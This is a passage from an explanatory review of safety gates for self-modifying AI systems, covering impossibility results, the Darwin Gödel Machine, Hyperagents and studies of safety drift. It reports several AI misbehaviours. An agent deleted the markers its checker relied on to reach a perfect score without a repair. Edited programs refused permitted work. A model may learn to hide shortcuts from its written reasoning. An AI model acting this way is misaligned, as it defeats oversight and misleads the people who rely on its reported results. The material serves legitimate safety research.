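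On a simulated arm without obstacles, the safety margin and the permitted distance both grew as performance improved. When Scrivens added obstacles, the margin in a typical run fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten regions and the permitted distance fell from 0.084 to 0.005, so the arm could hardly change any more. In one of the five runs with obstacles, the gate accepted six unsafe versions in 400 checks. In theory this cannot happen if *L* is high enough, but these runs used an estimate of *L*.

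In a larger test, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The distance check accepted 79% of 200 training steps, and a safety test with ten prompts found no problems at any of the 42 points where the agent needed a new region. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, 20 of 49 versions failed the safety test, and the test rated the final model unsafe. Scrivens concludes that the distance check works with any safety test but can only extend that test's result to nearby versions.

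### Whether a new learning rule can be a small change

Installing a new learning rule changes none of the robot's parameters at first. The distance check only measures how far the parameters have moved, so it would accept any rule, including one that ruins the robot over the next week.

The gate could instead check every version that the new rule produces. If the gradient's length never exceeds 2, a step at learning rate η moves the parameters by at most 2η, so a permitted distance of 0.3 allows learning rates that add up to 0.15. That is enough for one step at a rate of 0.1, or 15 steps at 0.01, before the next computationally demanding check. Using mathematical bounds for four language-model designs, Scrivens got a similar range of 2 to 12 training steps. These checks certify the versions of the robot that the rule produces, but not the rule itself.

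To certify the rule, the designers would need a limit on how much the trained robot changes when the rule changes slightly. That limit can be too large to be useful. In the one-parameter world from the section on proofs, but without noise, each step multiplies *w* by 1 − η. After 100 steps, *w* is about 0.00003 times its starting value if η is 1.9, but about 13,800 times its starting value if η is 2.1. The gap between the two results grows with every further step.

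Learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1 cause no such trouble in this toy world, so a minor adjustment to a well-understood rule could count as a small change for a training run of fixed length. Replacing the rule with a different program is harder to count as a small change. Scrivens's framework assumes changes to continuous parameters, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a constant learning rate and a rule that cuts the rate based on the error.

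### When tests can grow

Wu and colleagues prove a narrower result about when acceptances run out. Suppose that, at each attempt, no possible evidence is more than *C* times as likely for the actual candidate as it would be for a candidate with no gain. If the test at attempt *k* accepts candidates with no gain at most αₖ of the time, it accepts any candidate at most *C*αₖ of the time. Adding these limits over all attempts gives

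expected number of acceptances ≤ *C* × (total risk budget)

This is the extreme case of the Hölder bound, with β equal to 1, so it holds even when the budget falls slowly. However, it requires the stronger assumption that *C* is finite. Two overlapping bell curves with different centres don't meet it, because a sufficiently extreme measurement can be more likely under one curve than the other by any factor.

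The bound gives little indication of when acceptances would end. For tests with at most 512 results, each either +1 or −1, *C* is 2⁵¹², and a 5% budget limits the expected number of acceptances to a figure with 153 digits. Wu and colleagues state that controlling lifetime risk does not by itself mean an agent must stop improving. Their result applies only if the evidence available at each attempt stays limited.

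If later tests can use more observations, a gate can meet both of Scrivens's conditions. Suppose a rewrite is safe if its average score is above a fixed standard, and that safe rewrites beat the standard by at least 0.05. The gate could then run forever on a total risk budget of 5% and accept 80% of safe rewrites. By the sample-size formula for certificates, the first test would need about 8,100 observations and the millionth about 37,000.

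Endless improvement on one fixed score is harder. A score between 0 and 1 has room for only 20 gains of 0.05, so later gains must be smaller, and halving the size of a gain quadruples the evidence needed to confirm it. The agent therefore slows down as it runs out of room to improve, and a larger risk budget would not change that.

### What a designer can give up

The three impossibility results rest on different assumptions, so a designer who avoids one may still face another.

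| Result | A good rewrite is one that | Main assumptions | What the gate cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser and colleagues | Has a higher true score | Any program may be a candidate, and the gate always halts | Accept all good rewrites and no others |
| Scrivens | Is safe | Safe and unsafe measurements overlap to a limited extent that never changes, and the allowed risk falls fast enough | Accept safe rewrites forever at finite total risk |
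| Wu and colleagues | Has a higher average on a declared score | The strength of the evidence at each attempt has a fixed limit, and the risk budget is finite | Keep accepting rewrites forever |

Giving up completeness, the ability to pass every good rewrite, usually does the least harm. A test that requires a proof is sound, meaning it passes no bad rewrites, and it can always halt, although Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many improvements. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound set of rules fails to certify some safe program about as long as the rules. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens a vault only if it finds one. Because the rules are sound, they can't certify it, so it never opens the vault.

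Programs like this seem to be rare among random ones. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that short tests were usually right. But a proposer that learns from the gate's decisions doesn't choose at random, and may come to favour the exceptions. Pérez-Acle also points out that a gate needn't classify every program correctly. The robot's designers could require the gate to accept a few well-tested learning-rate schedules and reject any rate above 1. It could decide the remaining cases either way.

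Designers can also give up generality by restricting what a candidate may contain. If the robot may choose only a starting rate, a factor and a waiting time, its learning rule can't include a copy of the gate. The designers may be able to test every permitted combination, but the robot can't adopt a better rule of a different form.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that this sacrifice has to be much larger. He proves, under some conditions, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether a safety property will survive the program's next self-modification. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. But a question that is undecidable for programs in general can still have a provable answer for a particular program. The verified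 programs of Banerjee and colleagues kept satisfying their specifications while training changed the models inside them, although those systems could not change the code that enforced the limits.

Limiting the number of rewrites also makes the problem more manageable. Suppose the designers plan 40 rewrites with a total risk of 5%, and each trial has a separation of 1. With one trial per candidate, the best gate accepts fewer than one safe rewrite on average, even if all 40 are safe. With 16 independent trials per candidate, it accepts about 33. After the fortieth rewrite, people could review the robot and grant a new risk budget, but the original 5% would no longer limit the risk over the robot's whole life.

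Finally, the designers can accept a risk that keeps growing. At a constant error rate of 0.1%, a gate would pass about 1,000 of a million unsafe candidates. That may be tolerable for changes to learning-rate rules that a rollback can undo, but not for changes to the limit on the robot's grip force, where a single error could crush a battery.

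## What self-modifying AI systems have done in practice

Most self-modifying AI systems don't change their learning algorithm. They freeze a language model's parameters and rewrite the harness (the prompts, tools and code around the model), or they produce new data for a training procedure that people wrote. Tan and colleagues sort existing systems by the part they change. Some only revise an answer and keep nothing afterwards. Others change the harness or the training data, and a much smaller group changes several parts together. The procedure that produces the improvements is "almost always a fixed program".

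Gong and colleagues distinguish lasting adaptation, in which an agent carries its changes into later work, from recursive development, in which it also changes how it produces or approves later updates. Many current systems adapt without changing their update procedures. In robotics, Luo and colleagues found systems that revise reward code or training software, but no study on physical robots that isolated a gain from recursion. Developers therefore have much more practical experience with scoring and approving changes than with rewriting the learning rule.

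### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests on programming benchmarks. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps for 80 rounds:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
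2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a child.
3. The child attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Rewriting an agent's code is a programming task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher programming score will also make better rewrites.

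The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. The full-benchmark score is the fairer estimate, because picking the best of many agents on 50 tasks tends to favour a lucky one.

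The gains also carried over to a benchmark and a language model that were not used in the search. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved design solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the original design. Most of the rewrites were ordinary engineering, such as replacing a single string instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. In a control run where the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off. This suggests the evolved agents had become better at rewriting agent code as well as at the benchmark.

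The best agent's line of descent includes two agents that scored below their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A rule that required every rewrite to raise the score would have blocked that line. The success-story algorithm might have kept both rewrites if its checkpoints came late enough, and a Gödel machine's target theorem would have included the later gains. The archive is a simpler solution because a poor agent can serve as a parent without being used for real work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a score for an agent's clade (the agent and its descendants).

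Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits and kept a record of each change. They monitored the runs and found no harmful behaviour, but nobody had to approve individual rewrites.

### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in its language model. When given very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. The agent's code added markers to its records of real tool calls, and a checker used these markers to look for fabricated ones.

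One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real progress on the fault. Another scored 2 after only two rewrites, but it had removed the markers the checker used to detect the fault, despite instructions to leave them alone. The fault remained, but the checker could no longer detect it.

A gate that chose the highest score would have adopted the second agent. The researchers used only three programming tasks, but a larger sample would not have helped, because the agent would have scored just as well on the extra tasks. The agents could not see the checker's code during their rewrites. Zhang and colleagues report that gaming was more frequent when agents could see the code, but hiding it did not protect the logs the checker depended on. A protected layer therefore has to include both the gate and the records it uses.

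This is direct evidence that an automatic test can pass a bad rewrite. The rewrite was easy to diagnose, though, because someone could read the edited lines and see what was missing. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changed its model's parameters, and Zhang and colleagues left rewriting training scripts to future work because of the cost. If an agent had changed its learning rule instead, the effects would have spread through its parameters, and no one could have seen how its behaviour had changed by reading the edited lines.

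### Hyperagents and the improvement procedure

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure turns benchmark logs into instructions for the next rewrite. This procedure was designed for programming, so it works poorly on other tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, made the procedure editable. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) lists the earlier Gödel Agent as another system with an editable procedure for making changes.

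The researchers ran each method five times and report median scores. Hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark, from 0 to 0.71 at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and from 0.060 to 0.372 at designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand to the last two tasks scored 0.59 and 0.348, and the differences from the hyperagents were not statistically significant.

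A more informative experiment tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards, froze them, and gave each 50 rounds to produce task agents for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

| Carried over from earlier runs | Median gain in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 to 0.13 |
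| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense of Pu and colleagues, since the system revised its improvement procedure and then used the revised version. But the initial grader also scored zero because of its output format, so a meta agent that had learned to fix formats would have raised the score a lot by doing only that. The budget counted only rounds, so an evolved agent could also make more calls to the language model in each round.

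There is less evidence that the gains compound. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that started with evolved hyperagents reached 0.64, which was not significantly higher than the 0.61 reached by runs that started from scratch. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

Some of the meta agents' inventions resemble parts of a gate. They built trackers to compare scores across rounds and kept notes on which changes had failed. One agent found that its paper reviewer was accepting 99% of submissions, with 49% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 63% after a correction.

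In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the system scored them or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues also tried letting the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average score on the two non-programming tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the handwritten rule. None of these differences was significant, so protecting the handwritten rule did not measurably lower scores.

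The researchers confined the agents to containers without general access to outside networks and gave them no access to the final test tasks. They acknowledge that this does not stop an agent from gaming the score it sees during the search. The language model again stayed frozen. The experiment came closest to rewriting a learning algorithm in the robot task, where the hyperagent wrote a reward function to train a separate robot. A poor reward function spoiled that robot's training but did not impair the hyperagent's ability to write the next one, as it could if the hyperagent were training itself.

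### Failures that later versions inherit

A self-modifying system can retain bad practices it learned from a flawed benchmark. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which contaminated tasks led Hyperagents to adopt an insecure coding practice. Later versions inherited the practice and kept it even after evolving further on clean tasks.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once tests have exposed such a failure. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check permissions before acting. The models tried to make the programs more efficient or easier to maintain. One typical edit, which passed all the tests, stored the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed.

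After four generations, the researchers added a way to withdraw permission without changing the token. The edited program kept acting on its stored result. The original program, which checked permission every time, still behaved correctly.

The study followed 72 histories under this change, with three language models as editors. Of the 24 programs GPT-5.6 Sol edited, 22 became unsafe. The programs Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those Qwen3 Coder edited stayed correct. The updated tests revealed the failures, but whether the unsafe programs kept running depended on how the system used the test results. The table gives the number of unsafe programs in use after ten generations.

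| Basis for choosing what to edit | Basis for choosing what to run | Unsafe on the updated tests | Unsafe on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores | Old scores | 22 | 23 |
| Current tests | Old scores | 22 | 23 |
| Old scores | Current tests | 0 | 2 |
| Current tests | Current tests | 0 | 0 |

Retesting programs before editing them did not affect what was running. The system could even start a repair from an unsafe program without harm, as long as it retested programs before using them.

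The same problem appeared in 48 histories that used existing search software, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating its archive. In 22 of them, the system was still selecting the same unsafe program at round 100. Each of those archives also contained a correct program, but the unsafe one had a better score from before the change. In a matched comparison with updated scores, all 48 histories ended with a program that was correct on the updated tests, though three of those programs were unsafe on independent tests.

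Unsafe programs can also persist because gates usually keep the current program when every candidate replacement fails. This rule works only if the current program is acceptable. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and had two language models each propose two repairs for every program. In 14 of the 84 cases, both repairs failed. In all 14, keeping the current program left an unsafe program running, while returning to the original program restored safety.

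Rolling back to the original program is not always safe, because a change in the rules can invalidate every earlier version. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend rolling back only to a version that passes the current tests, and pausing if none does. In their main study, full testing and this kind of rollback each ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run on average, excluding the cost of testing.

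For the warehouse robot, this means a learning rule's certificate should expire when the mix of parcels changes, and the current rule needs retesting along with the candidates. Retesting would take far longer than it did for the study's short programs, which need no training runs. The study also had a correct original to return to, and its editors never changed. An agent that had rewritten its learning algorithm many times might have become worse at proposing repairs, and possibly nobody would know which of its old versions was still safe.

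### Measuring drift over successive updates

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure whether a system's goals shift as it improves. They compared each new answer with the system's first answer and combined four kinds of difference into a "goal drift index":

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds each. The distribution term compares recent answers as a group with the early ones. The self-improvement process stopped if the index rose above 0.44 or an answer broke all of its task's rules.

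| Task type | First score | Final score | Average drift | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications. Programming and mathematics had rules that a machine could check easily, but truthfulness did not, and a rising score was a poorer guide to good behaviour where checking was hard.

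The index is much weaker evidence about goals. If a model replaces a false answer with a true one, the change counts as drift. The meaning term runs from 0 to 1, so even a complete reversal of meaning adds at most 0.38 to the index, which stays below the threshold unless another term also changes. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that a system whose goals were wrong from the start could pass by staying the same.

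The experiment also had no comparison without the safeguards, so the results cannot show how much drift the safeguards prevented. The paper reports that 173 of 189 tasks settled down, but gives this as both 27.5% and 91.5%; the second figure is correct. Each round gave the model a prompt based on its last answer, and the paper describes no retraining, so the experiment measures how answers change under repeated revision. An agent that rewrites its learning algorithm could change its goals in situations that these answers don't cover.

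The verifier that judges an agent's attempts can also become outdated as the agent improves. Suppose a robot keeps a verifier that learned to recognise good grasps from the incumbent's attempts, but the successor grasps in a new way. The verifier may pass failed attempts, and a gate that relied on it would accept them too, no matter how many attempts it sampled. Luo and colleagues warn that training can reinforce such scoring errors, so that the robot repeats the faulty action on real hardware. A verifier that worked for the incumbent therefore needs to be checked on the successor's attempts.

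### Changes to training itself

*Safin-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a system that comes closer to rewriting a learning algorithm. In each round, the system attacks the current model to find weaknesses and searches for a training recipe that would repair them. It screens recipes in small pilot runs before trying the best at full scale. It then adopts the updated model with the largest safety gain, considering only those that still answer harmless requests and follow instructions well enough.

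The finished model resisted attacks much better than its predecessor. The success rate fell from 82% to 14% for one type of attack and from 64.78% to 32.08% for another. But the new model also had a different architecture, which kept hazardous knowledge in removable parts of the network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop.

As with the image network, the gate tests the trained model, not the recipe that produced it. A recipe that fixed one model's weaknesses could make the next model worse. The system also changes how the model learns, but it finds recipes through the same three stages each round.

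A change to training can also damage the evidence people use to judge that change. Suppose a language model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and mentions 80 of them in its written reasoning. If the designers then penalise it for every shortcut it mentions, it may still take 100 shortcuts but mention only 30.

Anyone who judged the change by reading the model's reasoning would see a large improvement. A statistical gate based on that reasoning would confirm it, because the model really would mention shortcuts less often. A gate should therefore count shortcuts in the model's actions, and treat its written reasoning as separate evidence that training can make unreliable.

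An agent that can rewrite its own learning algorithm could add a penalty for openly discussing shortcuts without intending to hide its behaviour. If the test for approving its changes rewarded a low count of openly discussed shortcuts, adding this penalty would be among the easiest ways to pass.

### Who decides at the laboratories

AI companies have begun to pursue recursive self-improvement, and a startup called Recursive is devoted to it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks AI already greatly speeds up the development of new models, although people still have to do some of the steps. That fits OpenAI's account of its own research, in which people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

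Conitzer also tried a small version of automated model-building as an ordinary user. An AI system trained a language model from scratch after a single prompt, then tested ways to improve it after a second. The resulting model was far less capable than the system that built it. The trial shows that an AI can carry out many of the steps by itself, but not that it can build a better successor.

Conitzer doubts that human approval will remain meaningful if people stop understanding what they approve. They might let self-improvement continue because the AI proposing the changes argues that they are safe, much as a judge may defer to a computer's opaque risk score when deciding on bail.

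People also disagree about how much is at stake. In *When AI Builds Itself*, a post for the AI company Anthropic that Conitzer quotes, Favaro and Clark (2026) argue that slow processes such as long-term drug studies would still set the pace of change for most people. They also encourage work on ways to slow down or pause the technology.

There is little agreement on when recursive self-improvement would make sense. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions for going ahead. One member could not imagine a reasonable list and declined to take part. The others proposed conditions ranging from fewer computer security weaknesses to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced systems.

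Conitzer thinks the members disagreed because they were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but reasons in ways people can follow, and still others imagined AI whose thinking people cannot follow at all. Better computer security would help most in the first case. In the third case, people could no longer give useful feedback on the AI's decisions, so a rule that requires their approval would protect them very little.
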